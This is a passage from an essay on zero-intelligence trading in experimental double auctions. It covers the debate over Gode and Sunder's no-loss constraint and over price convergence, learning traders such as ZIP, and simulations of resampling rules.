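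The 1993 experiment used a continuous auction, so the bound of 81% doesn't strictly apply to it. Its ZI-C traders reached at least 97% efficiency in every market. The bounds assume the worst possible group of extramarginal traders, and the groups in the experiment were less harmful to efficiency.

### The traders who should stay out

Extramarginal traders matter a great deal in an auction with sequential trades, even though removing them from an ordinary supply and demand diagram would change essentially nothing. Most of the variation in the table above comes from changing only their values.

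In their earlier work on lower bounds, which Sunder also describes, Gode and Sunder put extramarginal traders on both sides of the market. Besides the buyers who value the good at β, there are unlimited sellers with a cost of 1 − α. Expected efficiency is 100% if α and β are both zero, because the extra buyers can't pay anything and the extra sellers can't profit from selling to anyone. It is also 100% if α and β add up to more than 1, because the extra buyers then value the good at more than it costs the extra sellers, and their trades belong in the best allocation. Between these cases, efficiency falls to about 80% at worst, and it falls less if there are fewer extramarginal traders.

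Extramarginal sellers can reduce the surplus by taking a sale from a cheaper seller, but they can also recover some of the surplus lost when an extramarginal buyer takes a cheap unit. If a buyer at β has already taken the unit that costs 0, the buyer at 1 can still buy from a seller at 1 − α. That trade adds α to the surplus, reducing the loss from 1 − β to 1 − β − α. In the example market, suppose the sellers at 1, 3 and 5 have sold to the buyers at 4, 6 and 8, for a surplus of 9. The buyer at 10 can still trade with the seller at 7, which adds 3 and raises the total to 12.

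In the 2003 paper, Gode and Sunder simulated a market like the one-unit market above, with β at 0.4 and no extramarginal sellers. Average efficiency over 500 runs was about 91%. This market loses 60% of its surplus when the wrong buyer gets the unit, so that must have happened in roughly 15% of the runs.

They then added a price ceiling, which can largely turn off price priority. When the market rejected all bids and asks above the ceiling, efficiency fell from 91% to about 55.5% as they lowered the ceiling from 1 to 0.4. At a ceiling of 0.4, the buyer at 1 can no longer outbid its rival by going above 0.4. Its wide bidding range, normally an advantage, becomes a disadvantage because the market rejects 60% of its bids. The rival's bids are all valid, so it is two and a half times as likely to make a valid bid. If the first valid bid wins, expected efficiency is (2/7 × 100%) + (5/7 × 40%)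 = 57%, close to the simulated figure.

In another version, the market lowered excessive bids to the ceiling and kept them. Efficiency stayed at 91% until the ceiling went below 0.4. With a very low ceiling, both bids end up at the ceiling nearly every time, so each buyer gets the unit half the time and efficiency approaches 70%. The buyers drew their bids the same way in all these simulations and only the market's treatment of the bids changed, which is good evidence that the rules matter in their own right.

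Yet efficiency stayed high in the 1993 experiment partly because traders had to trade their units in a fixed order, a restriction that isn't part of the double auction. In the 2003 paper, Gode and Sunder explain that this order keeps most extramarginal units out of the market at the start of a period, because a trader can't offer its worst unit until the better ones are gone. When they kept the same supply and demand curves but gave each trader only one unit, efficiency fell, and it fell further when they added more extramarginal units. The added units were chosen to make the test harsher, because trading every unit would then have given 56% efficiency, compared with 88% under the original curves.

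Duffy also thinks the fixed order of units was quite important to the 1993 results. A person with six units to sell would probably start with the cheapest without being told. A program that draws prices at random would not do this by default, so the experimenters had to program the order.

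## Is the ban on losing trades a market rule or a trait of the traders?

Gode and Sunder found in 1993 that the no-loss constraint raised the random traders' average efficiency from 78% to 99%. They can credit the market with that gain only if the constraint is a market rule rather than something traders bring with them.

Gode and Sunder called the ban on losing trades "market discipline". According to Tubaro, they reasoned that people who trade at a loss would be unable to settle their accounts, so the trading institution has to forbid it. On this view, ZI-C and ZI-U traders differ only in that the institution restricts the ZI-C traders' bids.

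Treating the ban as a market rule makes sense if traders bring no money of their own. If the buyer in the example market who values a unit at 4 buys one for 7, the experimenter pays her 4, she owes the seller 7, and she is 3 short. Similarly, a seller who has to pay 5 to produce a unit can't cover that cost by selling it for 2. Traders who start with no money and trade a single unit can't settle any losing trade.

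But a trader with several units may be able to use the profit from one to cover a loss on a later one. A buyer who has earned 4 on her first unit could pay 3 more for her second than it is worth to her and still settle. A ZI-C buyer can't do this, so the no-loss constraint is stricter than settlement requires.

### What can a market's organisers enforce?

Gjerstad and Shachat base their objection on the difference between a buyer's bid *b*, the money *M* that she brings, and the value *v* that she places on the unit. It goes like this:

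1. The organisers of a market have a good reason to require that *b* ≤ *M*. A buyer who bids more than she has may be unable to pay.
2. To get from there to the no-loss constraint, they would also have to require that *M* ≤ *v*, so that nobody arrives with more money than the good is worth to her.
3. They have no reason to require that. If a buyer with $20 pays $7 for something worth $4 to her, the seller still gets the $7.
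4. They couldn't enforce it anyway, because they don't know *v*. They would have to question buyers about their values, search them for cash and confiscate the excess, and a buyer could still get round all this by overstating her value.

That leaves *b* ≤ *v* as a limit that buyers must apply to themselves. Gjerstad and Shachat call it individual rationality, which means making only trades that don't leave you worse off. They conclude that efficiency depends on the traders' behaviour as well as the rules, because ZI-C markets are efficient and ZI-U markets are not.

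The budget interpretation is even weaker when a buyer wants several units. Suppose she values the first at 10 and the second at 4. If her budget is the total, 14, she can bid 13 for the first unit and lose 3 on it, much as a ZI-U trader might. Preventing this requires separate limits of 10 and 4, which are not a budget because money saved on the first unit can't be spent on the second. Gjerstad and Shachat present this as an extension of the model, though traders in the 1993 markets could already have several units.

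They think that the talk of budgets misled a lot of economists. By April 2021, the 1993 paper had 569 citations in the Social Sciences Citation Index, and several of the authors they quote describe the random traders as subject only to a budget constraint. Preston McAfee and John McMillan went further in 1996, writing that well-designed rules can produce a nearly efficient allocation "even with traders who are incapable of calculating what is in their interest". ZI-C traders are a poor example of this, since a ZI-C trader never names a price that is against its interest. (Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that ZI-C prices converge, but that is a separate dispute.)

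### The exchange-economy proof

To show that *b* ≤ *v* concerns preferences, Gjerstad and Shachat rewrite the laboratory market as an exchange economy, a standard model in which people start with some goods and swap them. A buyer who holds *x* dollars and *y* units has the utility

*u* = *x* + *V*(*y*) − *M*

where *V*(*y*) is the total value of her first *y* units and *M* is the money she started with. Subtracting *M* simply sets her utility to zero if she doesn't trade. If she then buys one unit at a price of *b*, she has *M* − *b* dollars and a unit worth *v*, so

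*u* = (*M* − *b*) + *v* − *M* = *v* − *b*

Her utility stays at zero or above exactly when *b* ≤ *v*. Her starting money cancels out, so the condition is the same whether she arrived with $10 or $10,000, as long as she can afford the unit. Similarly, a seller with a cost of *c* who sells at *a* gains *a* − *c*, which is at least zero when *a* ≥ *c*.

Gjerstad and Shachat also show that this utility function describes the same market as the experimenter's list of values. They prove that a buyer who maximises it at a given price buys the quantity on her demand curve, and that the equivalent holds for sellers. For example, at a price of 6, the buyer with values of 10 and 4 gets a utility of 4 from buying one unit but only 2 from buying two, so she buys one, the same quantity as on her demand curve.

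The paper ends with the stronger claim that individual rationality is both necessary and sufficient for reaching a Pareto optimal allocation, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The simulations don't establish that it is necessary or that it is sufficient.

A ban on losing trades isn't sufficient for efficiency, because everyone in the example market can trade without a loss and still realise only 33% of the surplus. In that outcome, the buyer at 2 has a unit and the seller at 9 has sold hers. Both would gain if the buyer sold her unit to that seller for 5, so the allocation isn't Pareto optimal. Gjerstad and Shachat regard Gode and Sunder's 1993 result as a special case of a 1975 theorem by Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter, who showed that random proposals reach a Pareto optimum in finite time if everyone proposes only trades that they wouldn't lose by. But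 traders can improve on the 33% outcome only by reselling, and Gode and Sunder didn't allow resale.

A market could be fully efficient without a ban on losing trades, even if half its traders lost money. A trade adds to the surplus whenever the buyer's value is above the seller's cost, even if she pays far more than her value.

Gode and Sunder can make their main point without settling whether the ban is a market rule or a trait of the traders. Removing the ban lowered efficiency in all five of their 1993 markets, with the auction rules otherwise unchanged.

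### Why isn't it the kind of budget Becker meant?

Gode and Sunder's talk of budgets goes back to Becker's 1962 paper, *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, which is about actual budgets. According to Moscati and Tubaro's *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (2011), consumers in Becker's model choose at random, with equal probability, from all the ways of spending their whole income.

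Take a shopper with $60 to divide between onions and other food. When onions cost $2 a kilo, she can buy anything from 0 to 30 kilos, and she buys 15 on average. If the price rises to $3, she can buy at most 20 kilos, and her average falls to 10. The shares don't have to be equally likely. Peck (2006) sets up the same choice with a random number α that lies between 0 and 1 and can have any average. If α is the share of her income *I* that she spends on onions at a price of *p*, then

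average quantity = (average α) × *I* ÷ *p*

and this falls whenever *p* rises.

With the numbers above, an individual shopper still buys more onions at $3 than at $2 about one time in three. Across a hundred shoppers, these random variations largely cancel out, and the total almost never rises when the price does. This is why Becker claimed that market demand curves slope downwards but did not claim the same for each household's.

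Economists argued about how much rationality Becker had removed. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker's consumers still take prices as given. But Becker's limit is at least a true budget. A cashier can check it without knowing whether the shopper likes onions, and a shopper who hates them can spend all $60 on them. A ZI-C buyer with $60 and no use for onions would have to bid zero, because the ZI-C rule caps bids at what the good is worth to the buyer.

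Becker's conclusion is also about the slope of demand, not efficiency. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) argues that if choices don't reflect what people want, economists can't infer their welfare from market prices and quantities. Random shoppers could produce a downward-sloping demand curve for onions even if most of the onions went to people who dislike them. Sundstrom (2014) quotes Becker's remark that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational" and warns against reading too much into it.

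An example with one unit for sale and two buyers shows how much the choice of limit matters. One buyer values the unit at $10 but has only $5, and the other values it at $4 and has $20. Each bids at random up to a limit, and the higher bidder gets the unit.

| Limit on bids | Buyer at 10 bids up to | Buyer at 4 bids up to | Unit goes to the buyer at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 4 | 80% |
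| Money | 5 | 20 | 12.5% |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 60% |

When money alone limits the bids, price priority favours the richer buyer, who here values the good less. In the first row, the buyer who values the good at $10 can bid $9 without risking a loss, but she has only $5 and couldn't pay. So the no-loss constraint doesn't guarantee that trades settle unless buyers have at least as much money as the good is worth to them.

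### Gaining without maximising

Tubaro agrees that the constraint isn't a budget and suggests calling it "trade-at-no-utility-loss". But she thinks the constraint requires much less rationality than economists usually assume. A ZI-C trader accepts any gain, however small, and doesn't look for a larger one.

Tubaro finds the same kind of behaviour in the work of Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote about the value of public works in the 1840s. Dupuit's consumers never pay more for something than they think it is worth, but they don't try to get the best deal. His demand curve therefore shows the most that people would pay for each unit, whereas the more familiar reading is that it shows the quantity people would choose at each price to do as well as they can.

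This is why she objects to Gjerstad and Shachat's argument, which she knew from a 2007 version. They derive demand curves from buyers who maximise utility. She argues that this assumes perfect rationality from the start, so they can't then ask how rational ZI-C traders are.

The criticism of Gjerstad and Shachat's two theorems is fair, but it barely weakens the conclusion. They use maximisation to match the utility function to the demand curve. The later step, from *b* ≤ *v* to "her utility doesn't fall", only compares a trader's utility before and after a trade. Tubaro reaches the same result without maximisation. She agrees with Gjerstad and Shachat that the constraint belongs to the traders, and they disagree mostly about how to model it.

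How much intelligence it takes to avoid a loss also depends on how a trader learns what the good is worth. In the laboratory, a trader reads the value off a card or a screen and only has to compare it with the price. Outside the laboratory, as Tubaro points out, people have to work out what something is worth to them from their income, their preferences and the prices of alternatives. The ZI-C traders did not have to do this because the experimenters assigned their values.

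### Which unit comes first?

The programs also had to trade their most profitable units first. Duffy points out that the double auction doesn't require this order, and Tubaro draws on that point to argue that the requirement is a second assumption about behaviour.

She illustrates it with Dupuit's example of a household that uses 100 hectolitres of water. The first two, for essential personal needs, are worth 50 francs each. The next two, for scrubbing the house, are worth 20 each, six for the garden are worth 10 each, ten for the pond are worth 5 each, and the last 80, which keep a fountain running, are worth only 1 each. If the price rises from 1 franc to 5, the household turns off the fountain and keeps the other 20 hectolitres, since it would be absurd to give up drinking water for the fountain.

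Suppose a random buyer had these values and picked one of the 100 hectolitres at random before each bid. Four times out of five, its first bid would be for the fountain and no more than 1 franc, even though its first hectolitre could be worth 50. Under the rule on order, it starts with the drinking water and draws its bid from the whole range up to 50.

The rule that every trader must begin with its best unit is also stronger than anything Becker assumed, because it makes every individual demand curve slope downwards. In Becker's model, individual shoppers can buy more when the price rises, and only their total demand has to fall.

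Gode and Sunder explain in their 2003 paper that Vernon Smith and Arlington Williams, whose market they were copying, assumed this order "to maximize a trader's profits". This is awkward because Gode and Sunder imposed the order on traders who are supposed not to seek profit. Still, the order can't fully explain the traders' efficiency. Tubaro notes that Gode and Sunder also reported efficient results in 1993 from a version in which each trader could trade only one unit, so there was nothing to order.

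### Who sets the limit, who knows the value and who enforces it?

The ban is hard to classify partly because the 1993 experimenters filled three roles that usually belong to different people. They set the limit, knew every trader's value, and used software to keep bids within the limit.

| Market | Who sets the limit | Who knows the value | Who enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZI-C programs | Experimenters | Experimenters | Experimenters' software |
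| Smith's students in 1962 | Smith | Smith and the student | The student |
| A buyer on an ordinary exchange | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer |
| A broker buying for a client | The client | The client | The broker |

Someone else can impose a no-loss constraint on a trader without it being a market rule. In the last row, the limit comes from outside the trader, but the exchange has no part in it, just as it would have no part in a spending limit that someone set for an AI agent.

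It isn't clear whether the 1993 software built the constraint into the market or into the traders. Tubaro says Gode and Sunder programmed the experiment to disable bids above value, while Sunder describes the constraint as part of the traders' one-line strategy.

Gode and Sunder offer a possible defence in their 2003 paper, in a passage on the "duality of rules and behavior". They point out that many market rules can also be described as traders' behavior. For example, the trades are the same whether sellers choose the highest bid or the market gives it priority. Someone could similarly argue that it makes no difference whether a trader never bids above her value or the market rejects such bids.

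The trades would be the same whether the ban was a market rule or a trait of the traders, but enforcing it as a rule takes information that an exchange doesn't ordinarily have. An exchange can put the highest bid first using only the bids. To reject bids that would lose the buyer money, it also needs the buyers' private values. This difference is harder to dismiss because Gode and Sunder (1997) attribute efficiency to "externally observable rules", and a limit that depends on a private value isn't externally observable.

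### What can Gode and Sunder still claim?

A better defence is that real markets do punish losses, but only later and without anyone needing to know a trader's value. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* describes Becker's argument that producers can't run at a loss forever, so unprofitable ones disappear whatever their owners are thinking. Tubaro describes a laboratory version by Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987), who let people bid above their values but gave each of them a starting balance. The experimenters added gains to the balance and subtracted losses, and anyone whose balance fell to zero had to stop bidding.

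A bankruptcy rule might partly replace the no-loss constraint. If ZI-U traders in the example market paid about 6 on average, the buyers who value a unit at 4 and 2 would lose money over time, and those who value it at 10 and 8 would gain. The first buyers to go bankrupt would therefore tend to be those who should stay out of the market anyway. But until then they would keep taking units from buyers who valued them more, whereas a ZI-C trader never makes a losing bid. Bankruptcy also works this way only if a unit's value is money the buyer receives, as it is for a firm. A consumer who pays $7 for a meal is $7 poorer whether she values it at $4 or $10. The ZI-U traders in the 1993 experiment could not go bankrupt, so the experiment can't show how well such a rule works.

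In a later defence, from 2023, Sunder instead calls the no-loss condition a weak form of individual rationality, "almost indistinguishable from the budget or settlement constraints" that markets impose. He also acknowledges that the analysis assumes traders with "the judgment to avoid losses". He thereby concedes most of what Gjerstad and Shachat wanted, but "almost indistinguishable" still overstates the similarity. The condition is weak in that it takes hardly any thought to follow, at least for someone who already knows her value, but it can greatly affect who gets the goods. In the example with two buyers, replacing it with a limit on money cut the right buyer's chances from 80% to 12.5%.

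Sunder's conclusion is also more careful than the one from 1993, when he and Gode wrote that efficiency was largely independent of the traders' motivation. He now writes that the "relentless pursuit of self-interest" isn't always necessary and that a weak pursuit may be enough. The 1993 results support the later claim for the five markets tested, where the ZI-C traders did about as well as business students.

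Sunder still holds that efficiency is "predominantly a function" of a market's rules. Comparing ZI-C with ZI-U traders can't establish that, because both used the same auction. Changing the rules while keeping the bidding the same gives better support. In the earlier example with one seller and five buyers who never bid above their values, price priority cut the two weakest buyers' chance of getting the unit from 13% to 1.4%.

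## Do prices settle at the equilibrium too?

Gode and Sunder also claimed in 1993 that the no-loss constraint brings random traders' prices to the equilibrium. High efficiency doesn't show this, because a market can be fully efficient even when its prices vary widely. In the example market, for instance, the three intramarginal pairs could trade at 2, 7 and 5.50.

Economists also disagree about what counts as convergence. Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, point out that Gode and Sunder looked at the last prices in a trading period. Gode and Sunder wrote that by then, ZI-C prices reach the equilibrium "almost as precisely as" human prices do. A stricter test is whether all the trades in a period, including the first, are close to the equilibrium after the traders have practiced for several periods. ZI-C traders can't improve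 with practice because they have no memory.

### Why do random prices narrow?

A ZI-C trade always happens at a price between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. Suppose the pairs in the example market traded in order of how much they had to gain, largest gain first. The buyer at 10 and the seller at 1 could trade at any price from 1 to 10. Next, the buyer at 8 and the seller at 3 could trade at 3 to 8, and then the buyer at 6 and the seller at 5 at 5 to 6. That last range is the equilibrium, so prices would close in on it even if each one were random within its limits. Brewer and colleagues call this order of trades the Marshallian path, after the economist Alfred Marshall.

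Random traders follow the path only roughly. At any moment, the buyer with the highest value and the seller with the lowest cost are the most likely pair to trade, so they tend to leave early, and the range of possible prices shrinks. But the buyer at 10 may trade with the seller at 5, and the buyer at 8 with the seller at 3. That leaves the buyer at 6 with the seller at 1, and the last price can be anywhere from 1 to 6.

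Brewer and colleagues simulated 1,000 periods of an ordinary ZI-C market with an equilibrium price between 55 and 60. The last trades of each period were closer together than the first ones, but many were in the 40s, so this narrowing doesn't always lead to the equilibrium.

The narrowing of prices also starts over every period. Once everyone has new units, the buyer who values a unit at 10 and the seller whose unit costs 1 can again trade at any price from 1 to 10. Gjerstad and Shachat describe a wheat market in which the first buyer of the day pays $624, the next $371, the third $736 and the last $514, which is close to the equilibrium, and much the same happens the next day. They ask whether anyone would say that the price of wheat had converged.

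### How much closer do people get?

Smith measured convergence with a statistic he called alpha. It is the typical distance of trade prices from the equilibrium price *P*, as a percentage of *P*. For *n* trades at prices *p*,

alpha = 100 × √( Σ(*p* − *P*)² ÷ *n* ) ÷ *P*

The equilibrium price is 5.50, so the trades at 2, 7 and 5.50 have an alpha of 40%. Alpha would be zero if all three trades were at 5.50.

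*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reprints the figures for Smith's first test as a benchmark for markets of language models. The equilibrium price in Smith's test was $2.00.

| Round | Alpha | Typical distance from $2.00 | Average price | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 24 cents | $1.80 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1% | 16 cents | $1.86 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 10 cents | $2.02 | 5 |
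| 4 | 5.5% | 11 cents | $2.03 | 7 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 7 cents | $2.03 | 6 |

Alpha is higher when prices are scattered and also when they are all too low. Most of its early improvement came from a rise in the average price, which went up by 22 cents between the first and third rounds. The scatter around each round's average fell only from about 12 cents to 10. With five to seven trades a round, a single odd price could noticeably change these figures.

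Gjerstad and Shachat had more data and compared people directly with random traders. They used the standard deviation of prices within each period, which measures only scatter. The median was 8.53 across 150 simulated ZI-C periods, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that learn from past bids and asks. ZI-C prices were about five times as scattered as human prices.

The human figure leaves out the first five periods of each session, when people were still learning. That seems fair for measuring where prices settle, and it doesn't give people an advantage over ZI-C traders, who do no better in later periods than in earlier ones. The learning programs' figure of 1.74 includes their early periods. The factor of five would probably change in a market with a different range of values and costs, since that range limits how far random prices can stray.

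These figures don't contradict Gode and Sunder, who acknowledged that ZI-C prices were volatile and didn't improve between periods. But the no-loss constraint doesn't produce the kind of convergence Smith's students achieved.

### When is even the average wrong?

Random prices could be widely scattered and still average out to the equilibrium price. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, argued that whether the average matches the equilibrium depends on the supply and demand that the experimenter chooses. They showed that average ZI-C prices can differ significantly from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that the size of the difference can be predicted from the probabilities of different bids and asks.

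The example market shows how symmetry can make the average price equal the equilibrium price. Suppose traders may name any price from 0 to 11. The buyer at 10 bids between 0 and 10, and the seller at 1 asks between 1 and 11, so their ranges are mirror images around 5.50. The same is true of the buyer at 8 and the seller at 3, and so on. A trade at 7 is therefore as likely as a trade at 4, and the average price has to be 5.50. That is also the equilibrium price, but nothing in the traders' behaviour steers prices towards it.

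If the same five buyers face five sellers who all have a cost of 5, the supply curve is flat. At a price of 5, three buyers want a unit and all five sellers are willing to sell one, so the equilibrium price is 5. Competing sellers would undercut one another until they reached that price. ZI-C sellers don't undercut anyone on purpose, and they never sell below 5, so the average price has to be above 5.

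We can calculate how far above equilibrium the average price is if traders meet in pairs, each names a random price, and they trade at the price named first whenever the bid is at least as high as the ask. The average price for any pair is then halfway between the buyer's value and the seller's cost. With sellers' costs at 5, buyers with values of 10, 8 and 6 pay 7.50, 6.50 and 5.50 on average. The overall average is 6.50, which is 30% above the equilibrium price of 5. An auction that filled the lowest of several asks first would lower the average, but never to 5.

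Given enough time, this market is also 100% efficient. The buyers at 4 and 2 can't afford any unit, the other three all get one, and it doesn't matter which sellers supply them. *Time Matters* (Hanifan, Watson and colleagues, 2021) describes Cliff's work as showing that zero intelligence isn't enough for human levels of efficiency when supply is flat, but in this example only the prices are wrong.

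According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, which Cliff co-wrote, all five of Gode and Sunder's markets had supply and demand curves for which the expected ZI-C price equals the equilibrium price. Cliff and Bruten therefore called the 1993 price results "artefacts of their experimental regime". This is a good objection to the claim about prices, but it doesn't affect the efficiency scores.

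People don't automatically find the equilibrium in such a market either. In Smith's market with equal costs, prices stayed above the equilibrium until he repeated the test with real money. His unpaid sellers didn't mind missing a sale. A ZI-C seller also sets its prices without regard to missing a sale, and paying it would not change how it does so.

### How much does a trader have to learn?

Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a program that they called the zero-intelligence-plus trader, or ZIP. Like a ZI-C trader it never offers to trade at a loss, but it has a profit margin, *m*, which it adjusts as it watches the market. A ZIP buyer with value *v* bids *v* × (1 − *m*), and a seller with cost *c* asks *c* × (1 + *m*). Whenever anyone names a price, each buyer compares it with what it would bid itself:

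1. If the price led to a trade and the buyer would have bid at least as much, it widens its margin, because units seem to be available for less.
2. If a seller's ask led to a trade and a buyer still in the market would have bid less, it narrows its margin.
3. If another buyer's bid failed and a buyer still in the market would have bid no more than that, it narrows its margin.

Sellers do the same in reverse. (Hanifan and colleagues' summary table prints the first adjustment the other way round, which would make buyers who already offer too much offer still more.)

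A ZIP trader moves its price only part of the way towards the latest observed price. For example, a buyer with a value of 10 and a margin of 30% bids 7. If a unit then sells for 5.50 and the learning rate is 0.3, the buyer closes 30% of the gap by lowering its bid to 6.55, which raises its margin to 34.5%. If another buyer then bids 7 and no seller accepts, the first buyer raises its bid to about 6.69. The full rule, which Cliff (2008) describes as Widrow–Hoff learning with momentum, also carries over some of the previous adjustment.

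This is enough to correct the prices in the market with flat supply. Two of the five sellers can't find a buyer. When they see asks below their own, they narrow their margins, the other sellers have to respond, and prices fall towards 5. In simulations modelled on Smith's and on Gode and Sunder's, Cliff and Bruten found that ZIP traders matched the human data significantly more closely than ZI traders did. They described ZIP as a "slight upward revision" of the intelligence needed for equilibrium. The revision is slight because a trader needs no theory of the market or of other traders, but the program isn't especially simple. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* counts between 8 and 60 adjustable parameters, depending on the version.

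At about the same time, Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut designed traders that estimate how likely the market is to accept a price. Gjerstad later refined the design, and the refined version is the source of the 1.74 in the comparison above. In Gjerstad and Dickhaut (1995), in *Price Formation in Double Auctions*, a seller considering an ask of *a* looks back over recent trading and calculates

belief(*a*) = accepted prices at or above *a* ÷ (accepted prices at or above *a* + rejected asks at or below *a*)

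The seller assumes that a buyer who paid 7 would also have paid 6, and that buyers who turned down 6 would also have turned down 7. The seller then chooses the ask with the highest expected profit, (*a* − *c*) × belief(*a*). Buyers use the equivalent rule for bids.

Say that the recent trades were at 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7, and that buyers ignored asks of 6, 7, 8 and 8. Two sellers in the example market would then reason as follows:

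| Ask | Accepted at or above | Rejected at or below | Belief | Expected profit, cost 1 | Expected profit, cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The seller with a cost of 1 asks for 5, because it would lose more profit by missing a sale, and the seller with a cost of 3 asks for 6. A ZI-C seller with a cost of 1 would be as likely to ask for 10 as for 5.

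Gjerstad and Dickhaut report prices near the equilibrium and complete efficiency after several periods. Their traders don't guess at anyone's values, costs or strategy, and each one ignores the effect of its own offers on others. When traders always named exactly the price with the highest expected profit, they tried too few new prices and the market became unstable, so Gjerstad and Dickhaut had them pick at random from a small interval around that price.

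An even cruder memory may be enough to narrow the range of prices from one period to the next. In a model by David Easley and John Ledyard, which Gjerstad and Dickhaut describe, traders remember the highest and lowest prices of the previous period and set the limits of their own bids and asks between those two prices. But prices get stuck in the old range when supply or demand changes.

Some clever strategies don't help prices settle. Hanifan and colleagues describe the winner of a 1990 trading tournament at the Santa Fe Institute, a program by the economist Todd Kaplan that waited while others bargained, then took the deal when the bid and ask were close or time was short. It earned good profits but contributed nothing to finding the price, and markets with too many such traders become less efficient. ZIP and Gjerstad–Dickhaut traders also pursue profit, but they adjust their own offers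 to what the market accepts, and other traders can learn from those offers.

### What if nobody ever leaves the market?

In an ordinary market, prices among human traders could narrow both because people learn and because the traders with the most to gain leave first. Brewer and colleagues designed a market in which only learning could narrow prices. As soon as a trader used a value or a cost, the computer gave it to another trader on the same side. The computer also passed on any value or cost that went unused for two minutes. In the example market, whenever the buyer at 10 got a unit, another buyer would immediately have a value of 10, so prices from 1 to 10 would always remain possible.

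The traders were Caltech undergraduates, 16 in each of three sessions, who earned about $30 on average. They knew that new values and costs might appear on their screens but not where these came from. There were no trading periods, and the experimenters changed supply and demand once or twice per session without announcing it.

Prices still settled when humans traded. In the first session, the variance of prices fell from 85.5 over the first 100 trades to 26.3 over the next 100, and to 6.5 over the last 93 before supply and demand first changed. After each change, the variance jumped and prices moved towards the new equilibrium.

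The experimenters also ran ZI-C traders through about 1.5 million trades in each of six environments. The price variance never fell, and it was generally high even compared with the students' first trades. The design implies this result, because if supply and demand never change and the traders have no memory, every price is a new draw from the same distribution.

This is strong evidence that people contribute something to price convergence that random bidders don't, though it comes from only three groups of students. The experiment doesn't identify what they contribute. The students could remember earlier prices and respond to them, and the ZIP and Gjerstad–Dickhaut programs suggest that this could be enough to make prices converge.

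It is less clear that the students' prices settled at *the* equilibrium. Two of the environments had the same supply-and-demand crossing, between 55 and 60, but prices ended up at about 63 in one and 76 in the other. Brewer and colleagues attribute the difference to how fast units circulate. If traders quickly use the highest values, those values reappear more often and raise the effective demand. Counting each value and cost as many times as it appeared gives an equilibrium that fits the human prices much better. But this equilibrium depends on the trades themselves, so nobody can calculate it in time to predict the prices.

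Brewer and colleagues were puzzled to find that the average ZI-C price was also close to this adjusted equilibrium, although prices never settled there. In Cliff and Bruten's asymmetric markets, even the average price differed from the equilibrium.

### Random orders on the London Stock Exchange

Models of random trading have had some success with real prices, though on a different question from whether prices settle at the equilibrium. In *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003) tested a model in which orders to buy and sell shares arrive at random. Some are market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. Others are limit orders, which specify a price and wait in the order book until they are filled or cancelled.

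The model predicts the average spread, the gap between the best bid and the best ask, from four quantities: the rate *r* at which market orders arrive, the density *d* of new limit orders at each price, the rate *k* at which waiting orders are cancelled, and the typical order size *s*. The formula is approximately

spread = (*r* ÷ *d*) × (0.28 + 1.86 × (*sk* ÷ *r*)^0.75)

Impatient traders use up the waiting orders and widen the spread, while patient traders add new ones and narrow it. Cancellations also widen it. A second formula uses the same quantities to predict the price diffusion rate, which measures how quickly a price wanders from where it started and largely determines its volatility.

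Farmer and colleagues measured these quantities for 11 stocks over 434 trading days from August 1998 to April 2000, using about six million orders and cancellations. The model explained 96% of the variance across stocks in average spread and 76% of the variance in diffusion rate. They had derived both formulas before looking at the data, and their only free choice was the width of the price range in which they counted limit orders. But each percentage is based on only 11 data points, one per stock.

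These results can't be used to judge allocative efficiency because the model's traders have no values or costs, so there is no surplus to measure and no way to tell whether the shares went to the right traders. The model also has no equilibrium price. Its prices wander, and Farmer and colleagues write that intelligent agents are "clearly essential" for determining the level of prices.

The data also came from intelligent traders. Farmer and colleagues took the rates of orders and cancellations from real people and firms, then used the model to calculate the effects of those rates in a double auction. The model doesn't explain why traders were more patient with one stock than with another, which Farmer and colleagues treat as a separate and harder problem. Prices in the model also reverse direction too often, so anyone who noticed the pattern could make easy profits. They note that the real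 market has no such opportunities.

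## Does the result hold under other trading rules and for other goods?

In all five of Gode and Sunder's 1993 markets, random traders could name a new price after every trade, and the experimenters assigned each unit a value or cost. Other simulations have changed the trading rules or the goods. Some of these changes barely affected efficiency, but one cut it by almost half.

### What if each trader gets only one try?

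Under the 1993 rule, each trade cancels all other orders, which LiCalzi and colleagues call full resampling. They compared it with no resampling, where every order stays in the book until someone trades against it, and a random trader names a single price and can never change it.

They simulated markets of 40, 200 and 1,000 ZI-C traders, each with one unit to buy or sell. Values and costs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the equilibrium price was about 0.50. The table shows averages over 500 runs, in percent of the largest possible surplus:

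| Traders | Resampling | Efficiency | Lost to missed trades | Lost to extramarginal trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Full | 73.5 | 24.1 | 2.5 |
| 40 | None | 44.1 | 54.8 | 1.1 |
| 200 | Full | 91.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 200 | None | 49.7 | 49.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | Full | 94.9 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | None | 51.7 | 47.7 | 0.6 |

With 200 traders, the worst run with full resampling was more efficient (75.9%) than the best run without it (68.4%). LiCalzi and Pellizzari had earlier found a similar effect under four trading procedures.

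Without resampling, almost all the loss comes from missed trades. Half the buyers value the unit at more than 0.50 and should get one, but a buyer with a value of 0.80 has a 62.5% chance of bidding less than 0.50. On a single try, only about 15% of all buyers bid more than that. Some of the low bids still meet lower asks, but many buyers who value the unit at more than 0.50 never trade.

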